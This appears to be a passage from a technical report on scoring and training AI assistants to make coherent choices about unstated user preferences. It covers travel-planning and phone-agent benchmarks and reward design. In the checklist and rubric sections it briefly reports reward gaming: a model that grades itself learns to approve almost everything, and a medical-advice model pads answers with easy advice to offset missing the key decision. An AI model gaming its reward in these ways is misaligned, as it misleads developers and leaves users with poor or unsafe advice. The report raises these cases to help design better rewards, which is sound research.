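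Slot accuracy was so high partly because most of the 30 slots stay empty in most conversations, and a tracker gets credit for leaving them empty. *Cross-lingual Intermediate Fine-tuning improves Dialogue State Tracking* (2021) gives an example of a tracker that fills in five of 135 possible slots and gets two wrong. Its slot accuracy is still 133/135, or more than 98%.

The same thing would happen on the budget trip if the test also covered 27 extras that nobody wants, such as a helicopter transfer. The per-detail rule would then score 96.7% and the joint rule 95.7%, so the gap between them would shrink from ten percentage points to one. Their all-correct rates would still be 0% for the per-detail rule and 35% for the joint rule.

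Kim and colleagues suggest counting only the slots that appear in the true or predicted record. This lowered the trackers' scores to between 82.5% and 88.0% and made the differences between them easier to see. They also criticize joint goal accuracy because a mistake in an early turn usually makes the record wrong for the rest of the conversation. A test of an assistant can avoid both problems by counting only the details that the request leaves open and scoring the finished task once.

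A better system can have a much smaller gap between the two scores. In a competition described in *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019), the organizers' baseline system averaged 56.0% on individual slots and 25.4% on whole records, while the best team's system reached 97.1% and 86.5%. But these systems only had to record what users told them, which is easier than guessing what users left unsaid.

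Tests of instruction following make the same distinction by measuring both the share of instructions a model follows and the share of prompts in which it follows all of them. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios about unstated requirements also make this distinction.

### From single requirements to whole trips

In travel planning, the two scores are the *micro pass rate*, the share of all requirements that the plans meet, and the *macro pass rate*, the share of plans that meet every requirement. TravelPlanner, a benchmark from 2024, made them standard. *Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) lists TravelPlanner results in which GPT-4-Turbo met 63.3% of the commonsense requirements, but only 0.6% of its plans met every requirement of every kind.

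Cheng and colleagues also ran two newer systems on TravelPlanner. GPT-4.1 met 75.1% of the commonsense requirements, and a much smaller model they had trained for travel planning met 76.8%. Yet 25.0% of the small model's plans met all of these requirements, compared with 5.7% of GPT-4.1's. The two systems missed about the same share of the requirements, but the small model's misses were concentrated in fewer plans.

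The micro rate is the share of preference requirements met, and the macro rate is the share of plans that meet all of them. In one benchmark, agents infer preferences from a user's past clicks and bookings. On easy tasks, each user has one preference, so the two rates are the same, and GPT-4.1 scored 17.7% on both. On hard tasks, with four preferences, its micro rate rose to 22.2%, but its macro rate was only 0.5%.

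On similar tasks in TREK, the best agent did much better, but most still did badly. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 produced a perfect plan on 46.2% of the 533 tasks that had a solution. The median for the 15 agents was 6.6%, and the weakest agent produced none. The strict scoring doesn't explain the low results. Every task comes with a reference plan that gets a perfect score, and lowering the pass mark from 1.0 to 0.95 on every measure changed the outcome of at most one task per agent.

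*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on conversations in which the user's needs or the travel conditions change. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the best plans overall. It met 90% of the explicit requirements but only 64% of the preferences that followed from the traveller's profile. Across the 18 models, the share of explicit requirements met ranged from 46% to 90%, but the share of preferences met ranged only from 57% to 66%, so models that were much better at following explicit requirements were hardly better at suiting the traveller.

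The most common problem was pace. 99% of Gemini's valid plans had overly full days, too little rest or tight connections. An agent can't find this problem by checking one activity at a time, because a museum, a long walk and a late dinner may each suit a traveller who would be exhausted by all three in one day.

### One phone, one user and 130 requests

iPrefBench, which Ning and colleagues published in October 2026, measures unstated preferences more directly. Its agents operate a simulated iPhone with 26 apps that belongs to a fictional user, Jordan Avery. Before each task, the agent receives a log of 3,051 things Jordan has done, such as booking restaurants, sending money and going for bike rides. It can also put questions to a language model that plays Jordan and answers only what the agent asks.

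The 130 requests leave out some details that the agent can infer from the log and others that it can learn only by asking. Where possible, the designers gave the details it must ask about a right answer that differed from the app's default setting, so that an agent would rarely succeed by leaving the default in place.

A language model then checks an average of about five criteria per task. Roughly two concern actions, such as whether the agent made a reservation, and three concern choices that depend on the user. The agent succeeds at a task only if it meets every criterion. The checker's judgments matched those of human reviewers on 95.7% of criteria in a sample of 100 attempts.

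| Agent | Actions completed | User-dependent choices right | Tasks fully right | Messages to the user per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 47.7% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 64.8% | 39.2% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 60.9% | 36.2% | 0.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 63.9% | 36.2% | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 58.6% | 31.5% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 55.1% | 30.0% | 0.08 |
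| Qwen 3.8-27B | 77.5% | 54.4% | 26.2% | 0.21 |

All seven agents were better at operating the phone than at choosing what Jordan wanted. Opus 5 got 76.3% of the choices right when it could infer Jordan's preference, but only 51.3% when it had to ask. It asked for about 44% of the information only Jordan could provide, more than any other agent did, and about a third of what it asked for was unnecessary.

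Ning and colleagues examined every failed attempt by Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8-27B. At least 84% of each agent's failures included a mistake about Jordan's preferences. Sometimes the agent didn't notice there was anything to decide. Asked for a round trip "for a few days coming up", one agent accepted the dates the app had already filled in. In other cases the agent noticed the gap and guessed, for example by ordering a four-seat car for a ride "with friends" when Jordan's group had five people.

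They then added a clarification phase, in which the agent had to look for gaps and ask about them before it touched the phone:

| | Sonnet 5, before | Sonnet 5, after | Qwen 3.8-27B, before | Qwen 3.8-27B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully right | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Inferable choices right | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Ask-only choices right | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
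| Messages to the user per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Share of requested information that was needed | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |

Sonnet 5 needed about eight extra messages for each additional success, and Qwen needed about seven. That seems reasonable for booking a flight but probably not for ordering lunch. The phase also didn't make the agents better at telling which questions were necessary.

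### What a low all-correct rate can mean

Opus 5 failed on more than half of the tasks, but this doesn't show that its choices clashed with one another. Each task involves several details, so unrelated mistakes alone could produce a high failure rate.

A useful comparison is the *independence baseline*, the all-correct rate that an assistant would have if its mistakes on different details were unrelated. To calculate it, multiply together the chances of getting each detail right. On the budget trip, the baseline is very different from the true rate under both rules:

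| Rule | Independence baseline | True all-correct rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per-detail rule | 0.68 × 0.67 × 0.65 = 30% | 0% |
| Joint rule | 0.68 × 0.67 × 0.35 = 16% | 35% |

The per-detail rule produces exactly one mistake on every trip, while the joint rule produces either none or two.

For Opus 5, the published averages allow only a rough version of this calculation. An average task has 2.87 user-dependent choices and 2.09 actions, so the baseline is

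0.694^2.87 × 0.916^2.09 ≈ 0.29

Opus 5 actually succeeded on 47.7% of tasks, so its errors appear to cluster. The same calculation gives 10–20% for the other six agents, which succeeded on 26–39%.

This pattern is closer to what the joint rule would produce than to what the per-detail rule would, but it's weak evidence that the agents choose whole combinations. An agent that does well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones will have clustered errors however it chooses. Errors can also cluster when an agent never reaches the booking page, because it will then probably fail the action and all the choices that go with it.

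The estimate is also too low if the number of choices varies from task to task. Suppose the agent got each choice right 69.4% of the time. If every task involved three choices, it would get all three right on 33% of tasks. If half the tasks had one choice and half had five, the average would still be three, but the agent would get everything right on 43% of tasks. With only 130 tasks, the measured 47.7% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The clustering is therefore probably real, but it accounts for only part of the gap between 29% and 47.7%.

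TREK allows a similar check. GPT-5.6 met all of the traveller's requirements, stated and unstated, on 50.7% of tasks, invented nothing on 94.9%, and produced a workable schedule on 86.3%. If these results were independent, its plan would be perfect on about 42% of tasks, which is close to the actual 46.2%. Most of its failures are therefore consistent with separate weaknesses, mainly its poor record on unstated needs.

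A better test would hold the task fixed and vary the user. If many simulated users make the same request, and the assistant knows the same things about each of them, differences in difficulty can't cause the clustering. iPrefBench can't be used for this test because it has only one user.

### Scoring coherence separately

A developer can also score coherence directly by sorting every result into one of three groups: right for this user, coherent but wrong for this user, or incoherent. On the budget trip, 35% of the joint rule's results are right and 65% are coherent but wrong. All of the per-detail rule's results are incoherent. To improve, the assistant using the joint rule needs to know more about its user, while the one using the per-detail rule needs to consider its choices together.

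A program can check whether a combination is possible, as in TREK and in Xia and colleagues' count of software failures that appeared only in combination. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) go further in *TravelEval* and simulate the whole trip, including queues and traffic. They argue that adding up scores for separate events isn't enough, because where the traveller sleeps one night affects how long it takes to reach the first attraction the next day. A plan can also meet every requirement and still send the traveller back and forth across the city.

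It's harder to check whether anyone would want a combination. One method is to write out the complete wishes of many users who might make the same request, and count a result as coherent if it is right for at least one of them. This works well for the budget trip, which has only three sets of wishes. With 20 open details, even a long list would leave out many sensible combinations, which would then be wrongly counted as incoherent.

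Another method is to show the result to a person or a language model and ask whether some reasonable user might want it. The judge should see the request but not this user's hidden preferences. A judge that sees those preferences may mark a sensible trip as incoherent just because it was wrong for this user. The judge also has to see the complete result, not just pairs of details.

An assistant that books the same sensible package for everyone would score 100% on coherence, so developers should always report coherence together with both measures of correctness.

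### Two populations with the same averages

A developer could test whether an assistant uses the links between preferences by trying it on two groups of simulated users. Each preference would be equally common in both groups, but the preferences would be linked in only one.

A simple way to create the second group is to copy a list of users whose wishes match the probabilities of the budget trip, then shuffle the flight, hotel and third-night preferences separately among the users in the copy. In the copy, 68% of users still want the flight, but knowing whether a user wants it no longer helps predict whether they want the hotel. Some users now want all three extras and some want none, so the request can't mention a budget that covers only two. The linked users must therefore have their own unstated reasons for wanting exactly two.

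The developer then gives the assistant records of earlier users from one group, so that it can learn any links, and tests it on new users from the same group. The results should look like this:

| Assistant | Linked group: details right | Linked group: everything right | Unlinked group: details right | Unlinked group: everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-detail rule | 67% | 0% | 67% | 30% |
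| Joint rule | 57% | 35% | 67% | 30% |
| Always books flight and hotel | 57% | 35% | 57% | 16% |

Only the linked group can distinguish the two rules. In the unlinked group, the most probable combination is all three extras, so both rules lead to the same choice. The unlinked group is still useful for identifying the third assistant, which has only memorized one package but seems to follow the joint rule in the linked group.

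The developer must shuffle preferences only among users the assistant can't tell apart. If the assistant can tell business travellers from leisure travellers, shuffling them together would change how common each preference is within each type, so the two tests would differ in more than the links between preferences.

Since the two rules can agree even when preferences are closely linked, the developer should calculate both choices before running the test.

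Detecting small differences also takes many users. In the earlier example, where 40% of users want neither of two extras, 30% want only the first and 30% want both, the joint rule gets everything right for 40% of users and the per-detail rule for 30%. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level requires about 360 users for each rule. That is nearly three times the number of tasks in iPrefBench.

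A quicker test is to reveal one preference and see how the assistant's estimates of the others change. If the assistant learns that a user doesn't want the flight, it should become certain about the hotel in the linked group but leave its estimate at 67% in the unlinked group. An assistant that responds the same way in both groups is ignoring the links or assuming links that aren't there.

### Where simulated users get their preferences

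These tests need simulated users whose preferences are linked in a known way. *RecUserSim* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) builds simulated users to test systems that recommend things such as restaurants. It draws each user's characteristics from prepared lists with set probabilities. This can produce someone who dislikes spicy food but prefers Sichuan cooking, which is usually spicy. A language model therefore looks for such conflicts and changes one of the characteristics.

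The repair adds some links, but probably not realistic ones. Suppose 30% of users dislike spicy food, 20% prefer Sichuan cooking, and the simulator draws these preferences independently. About 6% of users will have both. If the language model changes the favourite cuisine of all of them, the share who prefer Sichuan cooking falls from 20% to 14%, and the total correlation rises from zero to only about 0.08 bits. The repair has changed how common a preference is, which the two-group test is supposed to hold fixed. It also doesn't add milder links, such as a tendency for people who like expensive restaurants to like expensive wine.

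In *Behavior2Trip*, Cheng and colleagues similarly sample combinations of preferences, using ranges based on real booking data, and have GPT-4.1 remove the inconsistent profiles. Realistic ranges for each preference don't guarantee that the preferences combine as they do in real people.

A model or a researcher may also be wrong about which preferences conflict. TREK originally ruled out 19 pairs of traveller types, including elderly travellers who enjoy nightlife. It dropped this list after finding thousands of hotels and other listings that suited both types in each pair, and after deciding that several pairs reflected stereotypes about age or disability. It now excludes only contradictions, such as a solo traveller in a party of four or a luxury trip on a tight budget.

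Some benchmarks avoid the problem by describing whole people. Jordan Avery's 92 recorded characteristics fit together, and Trip+ has 11 traveller profiles. But neither can show whether an assistant handles linked uncertainty well. In Trip+, the agent sees the profile, and fixed rules determine which preferences follow from it. TREK's table of needs works the same way. An agent that understood these rules perfectly would be certain of every preference, so it would make the same choices whether it filled in each detail separately or all of them jointly.

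iPrefBench also leaves out most of the cases in which the rules would disagree. Where Jordan's history gave weak or mixed evidence about a preference, the designers changed the history to make the preference clear. The inferable details are therefore close to certain, and the history is no guide to the others. Real assistants often face something in between, such as a user who has chosen a central hotel on two of their last three trips.

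Even if a developer draws the preferences independently, the language model that plays the user may still link them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, studied two simulators of users browsing recommended films and music. Each simulated user has an activity level, which should affect only how long they keep browsing. Raising only this level made the users choose more items that didn't match their tastes. In one simulator, it also raised the average satisfaction score for films from 3.18 to 7.44, and from 3.06 to 6.51 when nine out of ten recommendations were poor.

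Among real users, more active people gave lower ratings on average. The simulated users showed the opposite pattern, which the simulators' designers hadn't intended. Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by giving each simulated user an explicit standard, based on the person's real history, for judging whether a page of recommendations was good enough.

For the two-group test, scoring an assistant against each user's written preferences is safer than scoring it against the satisfaction the simulated user reports. If the assistant can ask questions, the developer should also check that the simulated user's answers match the written preferences. A simulated user who gives up the flight and then invents a dislike of central hotels would create a link between preferences in a group that is supposed to have none.

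## How to train assistants to make choices that fit together

Developers can use the scores from testing as rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a request, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The assistant's learned behavior therefore depends on whether an attempt gets credit for each correct detail or only when all of them are correct.

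### How a reward becomes a rule

If the reward is the share of details that are right, its average is one minus the average Hamming loss, so a model that maximizes it follows the per-detail rule. On the budget trip, booking all three extras scores 0.67 every time, while booking the flight and hotel scores 0.57 on average. Training on many such users would push the model towards a trip that none of them can afford.

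If the reward is 1 when every detail is right and 0 otherwise, the average reward is the share of cases in which every detail is right. That average is 0 for all three extras and 0.35 for the flight and hotel, so training favours the joint rule.

Like the two rules, the two rewards conflict only when the model is unsure what the user wants.

### Why all-or-nothing rewards are hard to learn from

A weak model rarely gets everything right. Suppose it gets each detail right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and makes eight attempts at each request:

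| Open details | Chance that one attempt is fully right | Chance that all eight attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 3% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 80% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 99% |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares each attempt with the others in its group. If all eight attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that request, even if one attempt got 19 of 20 details right.

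Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, measured this effect on TravelPlanner. They trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model on 180 travel requests with three different rewards. The table shows the share of test plans that met every requirement, averaged over five training runs:

| Reward | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit, plus bonuses for complete categories and a complete plan | 39.9% | 42.3% |
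| Complete categories and a complete plan only | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Complete plan only | 0.0% | 44.3% |

The smaller model never produced a correct plan before training, and with the strictest reward all five of its runs collapsed. The larger model started at 0.6%, which may have given it just enough successes to learn from. Its three results are too close to rank because their margins of error are 8 to 14 percentage points.

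Zhu and colleagues argue that all three rewards have the same best policy, so partial credit only makes it easier to find. This is true of TravelPlanner, where every request has at least one plan that meets all its requirements. In the budget trip, no booking suits all three users the assistant might be serving, so partial credit can change what the model learns as well as how fast it learns.

### A blended reward

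A developer can combine the two rewards:

reward = (1 − w) × share of details right + w × (1 if every detail is right, otherwise 0)

On the budget trip, all three extras earn (1 − w) × 0.667. The flight and hotel earn (1 − w) × 0.567 + w × 0.35 on average. These are equal when 0.10 × (1 − w) = 0.35 × w, which gives w = 2/9, or about 0.22. Training favours the impossible trip below that weight and the joint mode above it.

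*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm whose reward is the blend above with w = 1 − β. A complete response earns 1, and an incomplete response earns β times the share of requirements it meets. For the budget trip, β would have to be below about 0.78.

The same calculation for two earlier examples gives different thresholds:

| Request | Best choice at low w | Where the best choice changes |
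|---|---|---|
| Budget trip | All three extras | Flight and hotel above 0.22 |
| Museum tickets | No tickets | One museum above 0.26, all five above 0.85 |
| Four extras, no budget limit | All four extras | Bare trip above 0.88 |

A weight of one half gives a sensible choice in all three cases. This shows that a blend can avoid the worst choices of both rules, but the examples are invented, so it doesn't establish a good weight for real requests.

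The chosen weight may not have its full effect, though. GRPO usually subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread. If no attempt in a group is fully right, every reward is (1 − w) times the share of correct details, and the division cancels the factor (1 − w). The model then learns as if w were zero. If the model starts booking all three extras every time, every attempt earns the same reward and training can't correct the habit. The developer has to keep some variety in the attempts, or start from a model that already gets some bookings fully right.

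Another solution is to give no credit to plans that break an essential rule. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a response earns its weighted sum of scores only if it fails no essential criterion and falls slightly short on at most one. If the developer can check the budget and marks it as essential, choosing all three extras earns nothing, and the flight and hotel are the best choice at any w.

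*ScopeIF* (2026) gives graded credit for near misses but limits it so that a response that fully meets more requirements always scores higher, however many the other response half-meets. This scoring wouldn't rule out the impossible trip, which always gets two details fully right.

### Training on one loss and judging by another

A developer may care about the all-correct rate but train on something easier. Wu and Zhu found that training for Hamming loss worked better on four of the six datasets described earlier, and they explain this by how training handles each loss.

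Both losses jump when a label changes from wrong to right, so training needs a smoother substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. Wu and Zhu gave each label a penalty that is zero for a confident correct prediction and grows as the prediction gets worse. Their surrogate for Hamming loss is the average penalty across the labels, and the one for subset 0/1 loss is the largest penalty. If three labels have penalties of 0, 0.5 and 2, the first surrogate is 0.83 and the second is 2. Slightly improving the label with the 0.5 penalty would lower the first surrogate but not the second.

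With c labels and n training examples, Wu and Zhu's bounds on the loss for new data have the following form, leaving out constants:

| Trained for | Bound on Hamming loss | Bound on subset 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming loss | training loss + 1/√n | c × training loss + c/√n |
| Subset 0/1 loss | training loss + √(c/n) | training loss + √(c/n) |

The factor c appears because the chance of at least one mistake can be as high as the sum of the chances of a mistake on each label. If the number of labels quadruples, a classifier trained for Hamming loss needs 16 times as many examples to keep the last term of its subset-loss bound the same, while one trained for subset 0/1 loss needs only four times as many. Label powerset has 2^c possible classes, and its bound grows with the square root of that number, so each added label multiplies the bound by about 1.4.

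With few labels, the factor c matters little and the average penalty is easier to reduce. Wu and Zhu warn that the bounds are often near or above one, so only their growth rates are informative. When they judged the classifiers by Hamming loss instead, training for Hamming loss did better on all six datasets. On Scene, it got 10.3% of labels wrong, compared with 14.2%.

Wu and Zhu distinguish two approaches. The first estimates the probabilities, then chooses the best answer for a given loss. The second trains the choice directly. The proof that the joint rule is best for subset 0/1 loss applies to the first approach, while Wu and Zhu's bounds apply to the second. Reinforcement learning is closer to the second.

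### Checklists and rubrics

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit and certain keywords. They compared rewarding the share of requirements met with rewarding only responses that met them all. They then measured the share of instructions each model followed completely on seven benchmarks. Rewarding the share of requirements met did better in 17 of the 21 comparisons, though by only 0.7 percentage points on average.

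Their own method uses only all-or-nothing rewards, yet it beat the fractional reward in all 21 comparisons, by about three points on average. When a response misses some requirements, the method removes them from the instruction and counts the response as a success on the easier version. Using it for unstated preferences would need care. If a user wanted only the flight and hotel, removing the unmet wish about the third night could make the trip with all three extras count as a success. The method would have to keep the budget in the request.

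Rewards also depend on how well the judge recognizes a good response. Dash and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model as a judge. Their larger judge accepted only 55% of the responses that met every requirement when it gave a single verdict on the whole response. When it checked requirements separately, it accepted 86% of the requirements that were met. It was about equally good at rejecting failures both ways.

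Separate checks therefore help, but requiring a response to pass all of them can lose this benefit. If the judge's errors are independent, a perfect response to four requirements passes all four checks only 0.86⁴ = 55% of the time. Averaging the verdicts reduces the noise but also rewards incomplete responses. Dash and colleagues derive conditions that guarantee the reduction in noise outweighs this bias. The trip with all three extras does not meet these conditions at the accuracy they measured, because it always earns two thirds of the credit even though it is never right.

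Training with checklists raised one model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 73.9% to 85.0%. When the model judged its own responses without safeguards, its score fell to 55.1%, apparently because it learned to approve almost everything. An assistant that grades whether its own bookings fit together during training could fail in the same way.

For open-ended tasks, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge checks. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging the scores for each criterion as the default. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score.

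*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares these methods directly, using a small model that gives medical advice. "Coverage" is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. A language model judged both:

| How the criteria count in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
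|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separately, then summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| In groups that must hold together, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| In rewritten groups with added failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| All together as one rewritten unit | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The model trained with a summed reward learned to make up for missing the main decision by adding easy advice. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

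Grouping helps because a criterion earns credit only if the rest of its group is also met. Suppose a model meets three grouped criteria independently, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Its chance of meeting all three is the product of these, so a small increase in the lowest probability raises that chance by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times the increase. The same increase in one of the higher probabilities raises it by only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 times the increase, whereas adding up separate scores for the criteria would reward both increases equally.

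However, the results don't show that all-or-nothing scoring is best. Partial credit within each group of criteria and a single overall score both did about as well as requiring everything. With all the criteria in a single unit, about two thirds of the groups of attempts received identical rewards, so the model had less to learn from. No version regained the untrained model's appropriateness, and in creative writing the summed reward raised appropriateness by 16 points.

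For an assistant, this suggests grouping the details that depend on one another and scoring each group as a whole. The flight, hotel and third night would form one group because they share a budget, while the seat and breakfast could be scored separately. Smaller groups would also make rewards more frequent. The medical experiment didn't involve unstated preferences, so this use of grouping is a proposal.

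Some rewards account for dependencies between criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) arranges criteria in a graph and adjusts their scores for these dependencies. In *CM2* (2026), which trains agents to use tools over several turns, each checklist item can list others that must come first. With such a checklist, the right breakfast would earn nothing if the hotel was booked for the wrong night. A budget shared by several extras is harder to represent this way, because none of the extras is a prerequisite for the others.

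### Complete records and mixed ones

An assistant can't learn from a reward which preferences go together if the training data doesn't contain that information. Separate logs of flights, hotels and trip lengths would show that 68%, 67% and 65% of users want each extra, but only complete records from single users would show that everyone wants exactly two of the three. A model trained to imitate complete records can learn the probability of each combination, and the developer can decide later which rule to apply.

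Cheng and colleagues built 9,000 training examples. For each one, a language model played a user with a fixed set of preferences and produced a history of clicks, favourites and bookings. The simulated users sometimes clicked on places that didn't suit them but never saved or booked them, so an agent could learn which actions reveal a preference. If a plan has the right format, its reward is a score for common sense plus a score for the user's preferences. Each history therefore reflects one user's whole set of preferences, but a good score on one part of the reward can still offset a poor score on the other.

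Developers could also create negative examples by mixing details from two valid interpretations. On the budget trip, for example, combining the flight from "flight and third night" with the rest of "hotel and third night" gives all three extras. Every such mixture on this trip is incoherent because it contains either all three extras or only one. A model could learn to prefer the original interpretations to the mixtures.

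But many mixtures are sensible. If one traveller wants a window seat and tea and another wants an aisle seat and coffee, a window seat and coffee is still a reasonable combination. Labelling it a mistake would teach the model a false link between seats and drinks.

A safer version would train a classifier to distinguish real records from records in which the developer has shuffled each detail separately among similar users. With equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier would give "flight and hotel" a 69% chance of being real, because it makes up 35% of real records and 16% of shuffled ones. It would give all three extras together a 0% chance. If the details were independent, the classifier could do no better than chance, so it wouldn't penalize sensible mixtures.

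This report proposes mixed negatives. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) uses a loosely related method, creating a negative example by pairing a requirement with a response written before that requirement was added. Each example covers only one requirement, so the paper doesn't test whether mixing complete sets of preferences helps.

### Procedures at run time

An assistant can also make its choices fit together by working differently, even without further training.

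**One proposal is for the assistant to write down the assumed purpose first.** In the earlier example of work and leisure travellers, a flexible ticket and a central hotel each have a probability of one half. An assistant that chooses them separately could pick the ticket without the hotel, a combination that only 9% of travellers want. If it first writes "work trip" and then chooses both details to match, it gets both right 41% of the time. The user can also correct the purpose in one step. But a wrong purpose usually makes both details wrong.

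**Keeping a shared record of decisions (tested).** *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) trains a system in which a coordinator gives each day of a trip a city and a rough budget, and separate planners fill in the days in parallel. A shared record tracks the money spent, the venues already chosen and the type of transport, and rejects any choice that would break the budget or repeat a venue. A planner can also send back an assignment it can't carry out.

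The system met every requirement on 52.7% of TravelPlanner's test requests, compared with 44.0% for an agent that planned one day after another with the same model, training method and tools. When Bui and colleagues removed the shared record, success on the validation requests fell from 52.8% to 43.2%. On five-day trips, the sequential agent stayed within budget 98% of the time on the first day and 42% on the last, while the system's rate fell from 99% to 91%.

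The comparison tests how the agents divide the work, not which reward is best. The system's own reward combines a bonus for a valid plan, partial scores and a penalty for overspending. The sequential agent's results varied widely, from 32.5% to 50.4% over four training runs, so its average partly reflects some weak runs. The record checks only a few rules. It can't check whether a route is possible, and it works only if tentative choices can be cancelled at no cost. A real assistant would need to hold reservations and confirm them only when the whole plan is ready.

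**An assistant can check the finished whole and revise it (tested as part of a larger method).** *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans transport, meals, attractions and accommodation separately, then checks the combination against shared requirements such as the budget. If the combination fails, the system records it to avoid trying it again and asks the separate planners for alternatives. The paper reports that the whole system improved on the best earlier methods by 6.67% on TravelPlanner, but this doesn't show how much the final check contributed. In Chacón Sartori's programming experiment, a list of conflicts alone didn't help the third agent repair the code, which is a further reason to revise with the full request at hand.

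### Users with unusual tastes

Training on typical combinations can make an assistant stereotype people. Suppose half of all travellers want expensive restaurants, but only 10% of those who book the cheapest flight do. An assistant that ignores the flight has no reason to guess either way about restaurants, but one that has learned the link will guess that a traveller on the cheapest flight wants cheap meals. It will be right nine times out of ten, but always wrong for people who save on flights so that they can eat well.

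Reinforcement learning can make this worse. A model that imitates real records would still suggest an expensive restaurant to 10% of these travellers. Both the fractional and the all-or-nothing reward favour cheap meals every time, so training can remove the unusual combination from the model's suggestions altogether. If that happens, drawing several samples or letting the user choose between them won't recover the combination.

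The data can introduce the same bias. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to filter out inconsistent profiles, but a model that relies on stereotypes to do this can also remove realistic but unusual people. Mixed negatives carry a greater risk, because an unusual user's real wishes can look exactly like a mixture of two typical users' wishes.

Several proposed remedies seem reasonable. Developers could penalize combinations only when they break a known constraint, not just because they are rare. They could also keep unusual records in the training data and report the all-correct rate separately for users with rare combinations, since a good average can hide complete failure for a small group.

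An assistant should also give a user's own history enough weight to override the typical pattern. Suppose travellers with the unusual mix choose an expensive restaurant on 80% of their trips, and other travellers on cheap flights do so on 10%. After one expensive meal, the chance that a traveller on cheap flights has the unusual mix rises from 10% to 47%, and after two it reaches 88%. Developers could test whether an assistant changes its guess after about two expensive meals. If it still books cheap meals after several expensive ones, it is relying too much on what other people want.
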